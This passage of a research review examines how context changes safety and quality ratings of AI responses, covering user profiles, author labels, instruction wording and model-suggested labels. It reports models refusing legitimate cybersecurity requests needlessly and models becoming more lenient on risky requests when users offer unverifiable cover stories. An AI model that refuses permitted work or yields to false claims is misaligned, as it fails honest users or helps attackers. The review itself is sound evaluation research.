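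The abstract describes the influence of context on human judgements as substantial and gives a p-value below 0.0001, but doesn't give the size of the effect. The p-value doesn't show the size either, because with about 9,450 votes for each kind of context, a gap of less than three percentage points could produce a p-value that small if the votes were independent. The dataset records the percentage of raters who called each item safe, so anyone with access to it can calculate the shift.

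CASE-Bench also doesn't quite hold the response fixed, because raters judged queries rather than actual responses. In their lay summary, Sun and colleagues describe people judging "the safety of a response", but the data description on GitHub lists only a query, a context and the votes. Raters therefore had to imagine the response, and some of the shift in ratings may come from imagining different responses in different contexts, such as a careful overview for a police trainer and a step-by-step recipe for a thief.

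Seven automated judges labeled the same items. Their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% of items for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. How good these scores are depends on how often the majority's label changed between the two versions of a query. A judge that ignored the context would give both versions the same label, so it would get one of them wrong whenever the majority's label changed. It would score 50% if the label changed for every query, and it could reach GPT-4o's 78% if the label changed for 44% of queries or fewer.

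Sun and colleagues single out mismatch errors in safe contexts, particularly among commercial models. These errors can't occur with queries about child-related crimes, because the dataset labels all such queries unsafe whatever the context.

### The same advice for users with different vulnerabilities

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) held actual responses fixed, but used a single automated judge, OpenAI's o3, instead of human raters. Three models answered questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. o3 scored each answer for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with the profile of a particular user.

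One of the questions was "How can I get in shape for a big event?" The answer recommends a moderate calorie deficit and warns against eating fewer than 1,200 calories a day. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The profiles came from people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These writers invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each of eight themes, such as debt management, and filled in 14 facts about each client. The research team kept three profiles for each vulnerability level within each theme. The table shows the average scores.

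| Advice | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Scores fell by 1.7 to 2.2 points for highly vulnerable users, roughly from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". They rose slightly for users with low vulnerability, so personal details did not always make o3 stricter.

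The scores without a profile measure safety for a generic user, so they aren't necessarily wrong. Malaviya and colleagues would call such a judgement arbitrary, because the rater has to guess who that user is. The table suggests what o3 guessed. If all users had either low or high vulnerability, the generic scores would fit a population in which about 4% to 13% of those asking for health advice, and about 30% of those asking for financial advice, were highly vulnerable. A developer who publishes only the generic score doesn't show that the same answer scores a 3 for some users.

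The two-point size of the drop is much less certain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's scores against those of human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They take the similar pattern across three models and two domains as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. This is weak support because o3 produced all the scores, and it would produce the same pattern if it marked down any answer to a vulnerable person.

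A second experiment makes it less likely that the judge, o3, was reacting to the profile alone. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a user's profile to the question, had the models answer again, and had o3 score the new answers with and without the profile. For highly vulnerable users, the score given with the profile rose from about 3 to almost 4. The profiles were the same as before, so o3 must have been responding to the answers. But it still scored the same answers about one point higher without the profile.

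Safety ratings did not differ significantly between adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and adding the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. However, the two rankings were too similar to test this well. On average, their top five lists had 4.5 facts in common for health questions and 3.75 for financial questions.

The remaining point has at least two possible causes. The models may have used the five facts badly, or they may have needed some of the other nine, which only the judge could see. Answers written with all 14 facts would help to separate these explanations, but Kempermann and colleagues tried no more than five because they thought few people would volunteer more in a first message. A model could also ask for the facts it needs. *HelpBench* (2026), which found potentially problematic advice in one in ten answers about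 privacy, safety and security, recommends studying when a model should ask about the user's circumstances before giving a full answer.

### Automated judges that keep the same verdict

The judge in *Safe for Whom?* changed its ratings substantially when given information about the user. Other judges, by contrast, keep ratings that should change. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that when *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* asked common safety judges, such as Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, to consider a user's profile, they very often passed content that was unsafe for that user.

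Alloula and colleagues tested 13 automated judges, three of them built specifically to rate safety. The models were released between 2024 and March 2026 and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiments, the judges labeled user prompts. Alloula and colleagues report consistent results when the judges labeled responses.

In one set of experiments, judges received notes explaining unfamiliar words in the prompt, such as slang for alcohol. A user's situation can change the correct label, but these notes only help the judge find it. On 194 English prompts that depended on words or events from after July 2024, the notes raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the notes gave no consistent benefit, probably because most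 judges could already interpret the terms. Irrelevant notes did little harm in either set. The notes seem to help mainly when they supply information the judge lacks.

The judges adapted much less to a new definition of safety. Alloula and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed the rules in two ways. One set of rules made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" should be labeled unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, following the new rules would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5%, so they made at most a third of the necessary changes. These changes would have been warranted because the rules define what the label should measure.

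In control tests, the judges were about as accurate with no definition of safety as with the standard one, which suggests that they had been applying the idea of safety they learned in training. Most of them could follow an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe, so they were able in principle to follow a new definition. But under that rule, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, still mislabeled 15% to 45% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense.

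The most informative control replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and left the definitions otherwise unchanged. With these labels, the judges changed their verdicts in response to the new rules more than twice as often, though still less often than they should have. The original labels were apparently a major reason the judges kept their old verdicts.

This may also explain why o3 was so responsive. The idea that a diet plan is riskier for someone recovering from anorexia agrees with what models learn about harm, whereas a rule that all mentions of self-harm are safe contradicts it. The mismatches in CASE-Bench's safe contexts fit the same pattern, since a judge there has to approve a request that looks harmful. But these experiments used different judges and tasks, and nobody has tested the explanation directly. The failure to adapt also may not apply to all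 judges, since Alloula and colleagues cite a smaller study by Weng, Feng and Xie in which some of four judges did adapt when a strict definition became a lenient one.

Many reliability tests reword a judge's instructions without changing their meaning and count how often the verdict flips, so a judge that ignores its instructions gets a perfect score. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore uses a fixed record of a model's behaviour to test both whether verdicts stay the same when only the wording of a policy changes and whether they change when its meaning does, in which case a low flip rate is a bad result.

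### When the stated situation may be false

Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made dedicated safety judges resistant to changed instructions, and they warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead. The same worry applies to what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to be a security engineer. A rater who believes a false claim may approve an answer that helps a criminal, and a model trained on such ratings may learn that a cover story works.

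This objection applies mostly to claims that make a risky request look acceptable, like many of CASE-Bench's safe contexts. A person who wants dangerous information gains by inventing a legitimate job, but gains little by inventing an eating disorder, since that would normally make the answer more cautious. The kind of context that *Safe for Whom?* studied is therefore fairly safe to believe.

Even then, the possibility of a lie doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a share p of the people who make a claim are lying, an honest user gains B from the answer, and a liar does harm H with it. Answering does more good than harm on average if

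p < B / (B + H)

If answering a liar does 99 times as much harm as answering an honest user does good, answering is justified only if fewer than one in a hundred people who claim the job title are lying. If the harm and benefit are equal, answering is justified as long as most of them are honest. The harm should include only what the answer adds, which is small if a liar could find the same facts with a web search. Nobody knows precisely what share of these people are honest, but a rater might reasonably believe a job title in a question about phishing emails and disregard the same title in a question about nerve agents, because answering a liar could do far more harm in the second case.

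Ignoring stated context also harms honest users. Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, argues that models refuse needlessly because they react to alarming words, and that this slows down people who defend computer systems while attackers face no equivalent constraint. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes a similar failure, "consequence-blindness", in which a model relies on surface cues and overlooks what would follow from its answer. Most of the mainstream models in its tests were vulnerable to this. Raters who look only at the query would reward the same reliance on surface cues.

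*CyberDualEval* (2026) found examples of both problems in models that answer requests, though it didn't test raters. It took 50 cybersecurity tasks and added a sentence in which the user claimed to be doing coursework, defending a company's systems, testing a client's security or running a benchmark. Three of the five models changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of legitimate requests it answered fell from 53.4% with no claim to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra became more lenient, correctly refusing between 20.8% and 50.6% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. With so few tasks, the smallest of these changes could easily be due to chance, but the largest are less likely to be.

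CyberDualEval attached the same claims to risky and legitimate requests, so the claims did not help distinguish them, and an ideal model would have ignored them. Claims from real users are probably somewhat more informative, because honest users have more reason to describe a job they do. The result for Opus 5.5 also shows that a model can treat a user as less trustworthy for offering an explanation, which penalizes honest people for being open.

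A model can reduce the conflict by giving a partial answer instead of full help or a refusal. *FalseReject* (2025) argues that models shouldn't directly refuse many ambiguous requests, and trains them to give useful information for the harmless reading while leaving out unsafe content. A rater can approve such an answer without deciding whether the user is honest.

Rating instructions have to specify whether the stated situation is a fact or only the user's claim. CASE-Bench describes the situation to its raters, who can label the query as if the description were true. A deployed model sees only what the user has typed, and a rater reading a real transcript often has no more than that. This is one source of disagreement over whether a red-teamer's cover story produced a successful attack. The label "safe for a nurse on a hospital ward" is correct if the user is a nurse. But if developers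 use that label to train a model that can't check who the user is, the model learns that it is safe to answer anyone who claims to be a nurse.

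## Telling human raters who wrote the response

Raters can rarely check who wrote a response, just as they can rarely check what users say about themselves. If the coffee reply is attributed to a registered dietitian instead of "Model B", a rater who knows little about caffeine has some reason to trust it more, but no reason to find it clearer or better written.

Some experimenters show the true labels to half the raters and hide them from the rest, which imitates a website disclosing its use of AI. Others assign the labels at random or swap them, so the same text appears as both human and AI work.

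### Choosing between two labeled texts

The clearest effects come from experiments where raters compare two texts side by side. For *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues collected 16,200 judgments from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a human-written text with one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 and chose the more readable text, the better summary of a news article or the better argument. Some workers saw no source labels, some saw correct ones and some saw the "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels swapped.

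In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same three conditions with literature. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions of 30 of them, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style.

The table shows how often raters chose the text a person actually wrote. The last column gives b, the context term in the Bradley–Terry model, which here is the advantage a text gains from being labeled human when the other is labeled AI. It is half the difference in log-odds between correct and swapped labels.

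| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| News summary (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuasive essay (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 0.28 |

In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues report a preference of "over 30%" for text labeled as human, which is a relative increase over the blind condition. For readability, the share choosing the human text rose 16 percentage points from 48.8%, or by about a third. Swapping the correct labels shifted the vote by more, between 32 and 37 points. Haverals and Martin found a swing of 13.7 points.

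These values of b correspond to roughly 50 to 140 Elo points. They also look unwarranted, because anyone can judge the readability of a 70-word paragraph by reading it, and knowing who wrote it adds nothing to that judgment.

The Mechanical Turk workers may have relied on the labels more than careful raters would. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with an approval rate just above 80% and discarded only answers that took less than 20 seconds. If workers used the label as a shortcut, we would expect a larger effect on tasks that required more reading. The effect was largest for news summaries, which a careful worker could rate only after reading a whole article. But it was no larger for essays of about 250 words than for the short paragraphs, so reading time can't be the whole explanation.

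The literary labels have a different weakness. They read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so they contrast a famous author with a chatbot's model, and some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin later got similar results with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tried these only on automated judges.

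### Showing or hiding the true author

Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026), in *AI aversion?*, tested author labels on mental health advice. They took 36 questions and health professionals' replies from a Norwegian government service for young people, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Each of 440 participants, aged 17 to 21, read both answers to two questions. Half the participants saw no labels, while the rest saw each answer labelled with its true author, either "health professional" or "ChatGPT (conversational robot/chatbot)".

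Participants then said which answers they would recommend:

| Recommended | Author hidden | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 39% | 24% |
| Health professionals' answers | 27% | 46% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |

Their ratings on seven-point scales changed much less. When participants knew that ChatGPT had written an answer, they rated it about 0.23 standard deviations lower for making the person asking feel "seen and heard". Ratings of relevance, clarity and usefulness did not change significantly for either author. The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight differences.

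In their written explanations, 24% of participants who knew who wrote each answer praised an answer for coming from a health professional. When authorship was disclosed, the share who praised ChatGPT's answers as concrete and actionable fell from 34% to 22%, while the share who praised the professionals' answers for this rose from 5% to 16%. Readers should be able to tell from the text whether advice is concrete, so this part of the shift resembles the halo that Hosking and colleagues suspected in ratings of factual errors. Preferring a professional for their training or accountability is easier to defend, since a 17-year-old can't verify advice about anxiety.

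Two details make the comparison less exact. The researchers removed giveaway phrases such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a diagnosis" from the responses shown to the blind group. If the other group's versions kept those phrases, the two groups read slightly different texts. The researchers also excluded a third of the people they recruited, mostly for blank or nonsensical comments.

A field experiment with general questions found a much smaller shift. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people chose between human answers from the question-and-answer sites Quora or Stack Overflow and answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Half of the participants saw accurate labels showing who had written each answer. Both groups preferred the AI answers, but the group that saw labels did so somewhat less often.

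The reported logistic regression coefficient of 0.109 corresponds to an increase of at most 2.7 percentage points in how often participants chose the human answer. The study reports this as significant, but it estimates the uncertainty by clustering participants by gender. That method needs many groups to work, and here there are two or three. If all 3,206 choices were independent and evenly split between the conditions, the standard error would be at least 0.07 instead of the reported 0.051, and the p-value would be about 0.12 or higher. The data show at most a slight weakening, not the reversal claimed in the title.

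Telling readers how much a language model contributed to a text can raise their trust in it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts reported neutral trust when they didn't know how much a model had contributed and positive trust when they did, even for abstracts that a model had written entirely. The uninformed readers had to guess the author, which may have made them suspicious of all the abstracts.

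### Rating one text at a time

When raters score each text separately, labels usually change the average by a small fraction of a point. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people read news stories, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes, all written without AI. Each person rated three texts in random order, one with a human byline, one with a human byline "with AI assistance" and one labeled "AI-generated". Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.36 for the human byline, 3.30 for the byline with AI assistance and 3.27 for the "AI-generated" label. Participants also rated the human author about a tenth of a point better qualified.

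The labels had no significant effect on ratings of originality, presentation or trustworthiness, or on how likely people were to share the text. When participants explained their choice of text, they talked about their own experience, such as having suffered from anxiety, and almost none mentioned the author. But a byline is easy to overlook, and people may not report every influence on their choices.

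Creative writing shows a more consistent penalty, although an early study by Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on evaluations. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), their later series of 16 experiments with 27,491 people, found that people rate text lower when they believe AI wrote it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

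The first experiment in the series used poems by ChatGPT about impermanence, regret and memory. Each of 1,342 people read one poem, with a note saying that either "the Artificial Intelligence (AI) tool ChatGPT" or "a poet" had written it. The same poems scored lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment when the note named ChatGPT. Later experiments described the supposed human author only as "a participant in a prior study", and most still found a penalty, so respect for professional poets can't fully explain the penalty.

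PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that perceived authenticity was the strongest factor explaining the lower ratings across the series. This is weak evidence about the cause, because people who have just learned that a machine wrote a poem will probably call it inauthentic for that reason. It also raises the question of whether the penalty is a mistake. A reader may reasonably enjoy a poem about regret less on learning that nobody felt the regret, but a lower score for the quality of the writing is harder to justify.

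In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical comments on news articles were, from 1 to 5, a quality that does not depend on the author. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One of these argued that people should keep fearing snakes because the fear had protected Nepalese people for so long. Each participant saw either no label or one randomly assigned authorship label on every comment.

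| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Raters scored sound comments similarly under every label. Those who saw no label were about as strict as those who believed they were reading AI comments, so the human label seems to have made raters lenient. The two groups who saw human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) had described a similar pattern for marketing and campaign content and concluded that raters favor humans more than they avoid AI.

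A difference of nearly a full point is far larger than those in the other rating experiments and needs replication. If it replicates, it supports the shortcut explanation, because raters who trust the author may check the reasoning less. In that case, asking raters to look for errors would protect the ratings only if they do check for them.

### People and automated judges with the same labels

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CASE-Bench researchers, gave people and automated judges the same task and measured where each directed attention. They used 150 health questions, each with one answer by human professionals and one by GPT-4o. Domain experts checked that the two sets of answers were comparable in length, format and relevance. Either answer could be labeled as human or AI-written.

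Forty people, most of them under 35, read 12 answers each. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels. The participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several aspects of trust, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

| True author | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Averaged across answers by GPT-4o and by professionals, trust was 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. The true author mattered more, since GPT-4o's answers scored 0.23 points higher than the professionals' whatever the label. GPT-4o's answers scored higher even when both were labeled correctly.

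The paper reports the label effect as 0.39 (p < 0.001) in its text but as 0.23 (p = 0.01) in its table and appendix. The averages fit the smaller figure, because they differ by 0.13 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation. The paper also gives the labels as "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated" in one place and as "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence" in another. If participants saw the word "Professionals", they had a better reason to trust the label.

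A 60 Hz eye-tracker showed that participants fixated on the label more often when it named a human and on the answer more often when the label named AI. Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of supposed AI answers, which fits the shorter completion times under human labels in *Label Over Logic?*. Sun and El Ali also report that 40 people in an eye-tracking lab study trusted text more when AI wrote it and when it was labeled as human, but these may be the same participants, so the study is not clearly a replication.

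Eight automated judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then rated the answers under each label. All eight gave answers higher trust scores when they were labeled as human-written, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Like the human raters, all eight preferred GPT-4o's answers to the professionals' when the labels were balanced.

To see what happened inside the judges, Sun and colleagues examined six open models whose internal values they could read. A language model processes text as *tokens* (words or parts of words), and its attention weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Sun and colleagues took these weights from the last layer at the moment the model produced its rating. They added up the attention to the label and to the answer, divided each sum by the number of tokens, and compared the results:

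LogRatio = log(attention per label token / attention per answer token)

A ratio above zero means the average label token received more attention than the average answer token. The ratio was above zero for every model and higher with the human label than with the AI label, which resembles the pattern in people's gaze.

Average attention per token can easily mislead. Suppose a label of 8 tokens receives 4% of a model's attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 50%. The label then gets twice as much attention per token, although the answer gets more than twelve times as much in total. A short label also has no filler words to lower its average.

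A control condition gives stronger evidence that high attention to a label doesn't mean the label raises the score. When Sun and colleagues replaced the author with the meaningless text "[TAG]", it often drew the most attention, yet the judges' trust scores were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label. Sun and colleagues treat both gaze and attention weights as correlates that can't establish a cause.

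The control suggests that the AI label lowered the judges' scores, whereas in *Label Over Logic?* the human label raised people's scores. *Label Effects* has no results from people who rated responses without a meaningful label, so it can't show whether people and judges differed in this way on the same task.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the judges were. For each rating, they took the probability p(y) that the model assigned to each score y from 1 to 5 and calculated the entropy:

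E = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of one score and highest when all five are equally likely. It was generally higher with the AI label, and similar for the human label and the meaningless one. The AI label made the judges give lower trust scores with less certainty, though a less extreme score can also be less certain even if the model interprets the answer the same way.

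Source labels may not affect automated judges in every task. In the comparison by Nahar and colleagues, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference between any two labels when they judged logic. Two of those models were also tested in *Label Effects*. The results may differ because an author's identity is evidence about whether to trust medical information but not about whether an argument is valid.

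Even so, some of the shift in *Label Effects* could be unwarranted. The judges' trust score averages 13 items, including whether the answer is easy to read. The paper does not report the label's effect on each item, so readers cannot tell whether the judges only trusted the answer less or also rated the writing lower.

### When a label leaves opinions unchanged

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured whether readers changed their minds. They had GPT-4o argue for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the message labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy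 expert, or without a label.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. This increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger), and practically the same with the AI label as with no label. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed that one. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the messages or whether they would share them.

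This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the messages' average effect. The estimated loss was 1.82 points (p = 0.063) among readers who believed their label. Older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label, by 3.13 points. A 6.2% drop in persuasion, matching the drop for creative writing, would be too small to detect here.

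Part of the contrast with the other experiments is explained by what each one measured. In a nationally representative survey experiment with 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy lowered the article's perceived accuracy but did not change support for the policy. The same people answered both questions about the same article, so this tests the explanation more directly than comparing separate studies does. A reader can distrust an article somewhat and still find its argument convincing. But Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change in perceived accuracy either, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole contrast.

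In some experiments, labels do reduce persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes a 554-person experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which a conversation with a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their own messages stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on evidence and logic, which readers can assess without trusting the author. Ji and Zhang's finding about strong arguments fits this suggestion.

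Labels on images have a clearer effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Much of this reduction is warranted, because a generated image, unlike a photograph, isn't evidence that something happened. A policy argument doesn't become weaker in the same way when a machine writes it.

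The rating task matters too. Gallegos and colleagues showed each reader a single message, while Zhu and colleagues put a human label and an AI label side by side and made readers choose. A forced choice makes a slight preference look large. If two answers are equally good and their scores vary independently, the gap of a fifth of a standard deviation in *Label Effects* would lead about 56% of raters to choose the one with the human label. For equally good texts, the b found by Haverals and Martin gives 57%, while the values from Zhu and colleagues give 66% to 69%. The format could therefore explain why the literary result looks larger than a small change in ratings, but it could not explain the whole effect on Mechanical Turk.

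Seeing both kinds of label may also change what an AI label means to raters. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which the AI label reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This would help explain the weak result for single messages. However, people who read only one poem each still rated it lower when it was attributed to ChatGPT, so the pattern isn't a general rule.

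How the label's wording affects ratings is harder to assess. Gallegos and colleagues described both supposed authors as experts, whereas the mental-health study compared a health professional with a chatbot, so some of the shift in that study probably reflects the difference in qualifications. Matching the supposed authors' status does not always remove the shift, though, because the plain labels used by Zhu and colleagues produced the largest one.

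Readers also differ in what they take an AI label to mean. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Altay and Gilardi linked distrust of AI-labeled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. Saying that a human took part doesn't reliably improve ratings. In the story experiments, people judged writing by a person who had used AI as a tool as harshly as writing by AI alone, but Nahar and colleagues found that people were as lenient when the label was "human with AI assistance" as when it was "human".

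The outcome has the best support of the three explanations, because at least one experiment varied it while keeping the article and the readers the same. To test the other two, researchers would need to show the same texts both singly and in pairs, with labels that vary the author's expertise separately from whether the author is human.

### The name of a particular model

Raters who help to train or rank models usually compare two AI responses, so the labels seldom distinguish a human from an AI. They might instead show that one response comes from ChatGPT and the other from DeepSeek. Arena avoids this by keeping the models anonymous during voting.

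Several of the experiments named a model. They labelled the poems and the advice to young Norwegians as ChatGPT's, and the literary passages as GPT-4's. But the alternative in each case was a human author, so we can't separate the effect of the model's name from the effect of learning that the author was a machine. None of these experiments showed the same response under the names of two different models.

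The evidence on "human" and "AI" labels therefore does not establish how a model's brand affects ratings. The effect of brand could be smaller, because two AI models contrast less than a human and an AI. It could also be larger for raters with firm opinions about a company or its country. Different groups could favor different brands, which an average over all raters would hide. A suitable experiment would ask raters what they think of each company, then show them the same response, randomly labeled as written by ChatGPT, DeepSeek or an unnamed AI model.

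## Question wording, suggested labels and swapped choices

The rating task itself adds context, even when the author's name is hidden. A rater reads a question and chooses from a fixed set of answers. Sometimes the screen also shows a label a model suggested, or a record of the choice the rater just made. Any of these can change while the AI response stays the same.

### Rewording the instructions

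Language models often give different labels after a slight change to their instructions. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested whether people do too, by making the same wording changes for people and five open models. The two tasks were choosing the emotion that fitted a text and scoring how offensive a text was. The texts weren't AI responses, but scoring offensiveness resembles safety labeling.

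Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Some variants misspelled a label, listed the labels in another order or told raters to be careful. Others replaced the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. Ten people labeled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

Five of the nine variants significantly changed people's offensiveness labels, and three of the nine changed their emotion labels. Chance alone would produce about one significant result across the 18 tests. The offensiveness labels shifted when the instructions reversed the order of the labels, changed their number or intensity, added definitions or required a confidence score. The emotion labels shifted when the instructions used synonyms for the labels, contained a misspelled label or included a request to be careful. That request barely affected the models.

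These tests probably overstate the effect. They treat every label as independent, but each person labeled about 20 texts, so a few harsh raters in one group could shift many labels at once.

Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the distribution of labels under each variant and the distribution under the basic instruction, where zero means the two are identical. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This doesn't mean that people were more sensitive, because each human distribution came from ten answers and each model distribution from 100, and small samples differ more by chance. The standard deviation across variants is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' labels depended much more on which words had changed.

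Li and colleagues conclude that misspellings and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models. Their tests support this only partly, because reversing the labels changed people's offensiveness ratings and a misspelled label changed people's emotion ratings.

Some of these shifts are justified. A scale with more steps can't produce the same distribution of labels, and raters who are given a definition of "offensive" know what to measure. The effect of reversing the labels is harder to justify, because the question and the available answers stay the same.

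### Scores and preferences from the same raters

Asking for a different kind of answer is a bigger change. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. In one task, 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course scored each response for quality from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same people saw both responses together and chose the better one or neither. Someone who scores one response higher than the other should also prefer it when comparing the two.

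Raters' direct choices matched the choices implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, about as often as two different raters' direct choices matched each other (59%). The gap is wider (0.50 against 0.40) when measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

Only 12% of the comparisons were outright reversals. In another 28%, a rater preferred one response in one format and called a tie in the other. This can happen because a rater who finds A slightly better may still give both responses a 4. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could have measured by having a group answer twice in the same format.

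Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided raters in one format also did so in the other. But with two raters per item, one careless answer can make an item look disputed, so the overlap would be low even if the same items were hard in both formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's firmer result is that raters agreed with each other about as much when choosing between two responses as when scoring them. Developers often collect pairwise choices because they expect them to be more reliable than scores.

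### Labels suggested by a model

To save effort, some projects have a language model label the data first and ask people to check its work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels. The figures here come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators; the published abstract reports 350.

The main experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters could apply any of 20 labels, such as one for mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group of raters worked without help, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

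When raters couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it proposed. With the suggestions on screen, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. The raters didn't work faster with the suggestions, though part of their extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the speakers. When raters worked alone, they applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes, but when they saw GPT-4's list, they applied it to 19. The second set of labels would make this motive seem nearly five times as common.

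Models then scored much better against the assisted labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the same comparison gave 0.44 and 0.79. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from changes in the human labels.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a similar pattern among four policy experts. They assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India, with and without GPT-4's suggestions. On average, the experts chose 44% of GPT-4's topic labels when they worked alone and 71% when they saw its suggestions. Unlike the crowdworkers, they worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

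### Anchoring or correction

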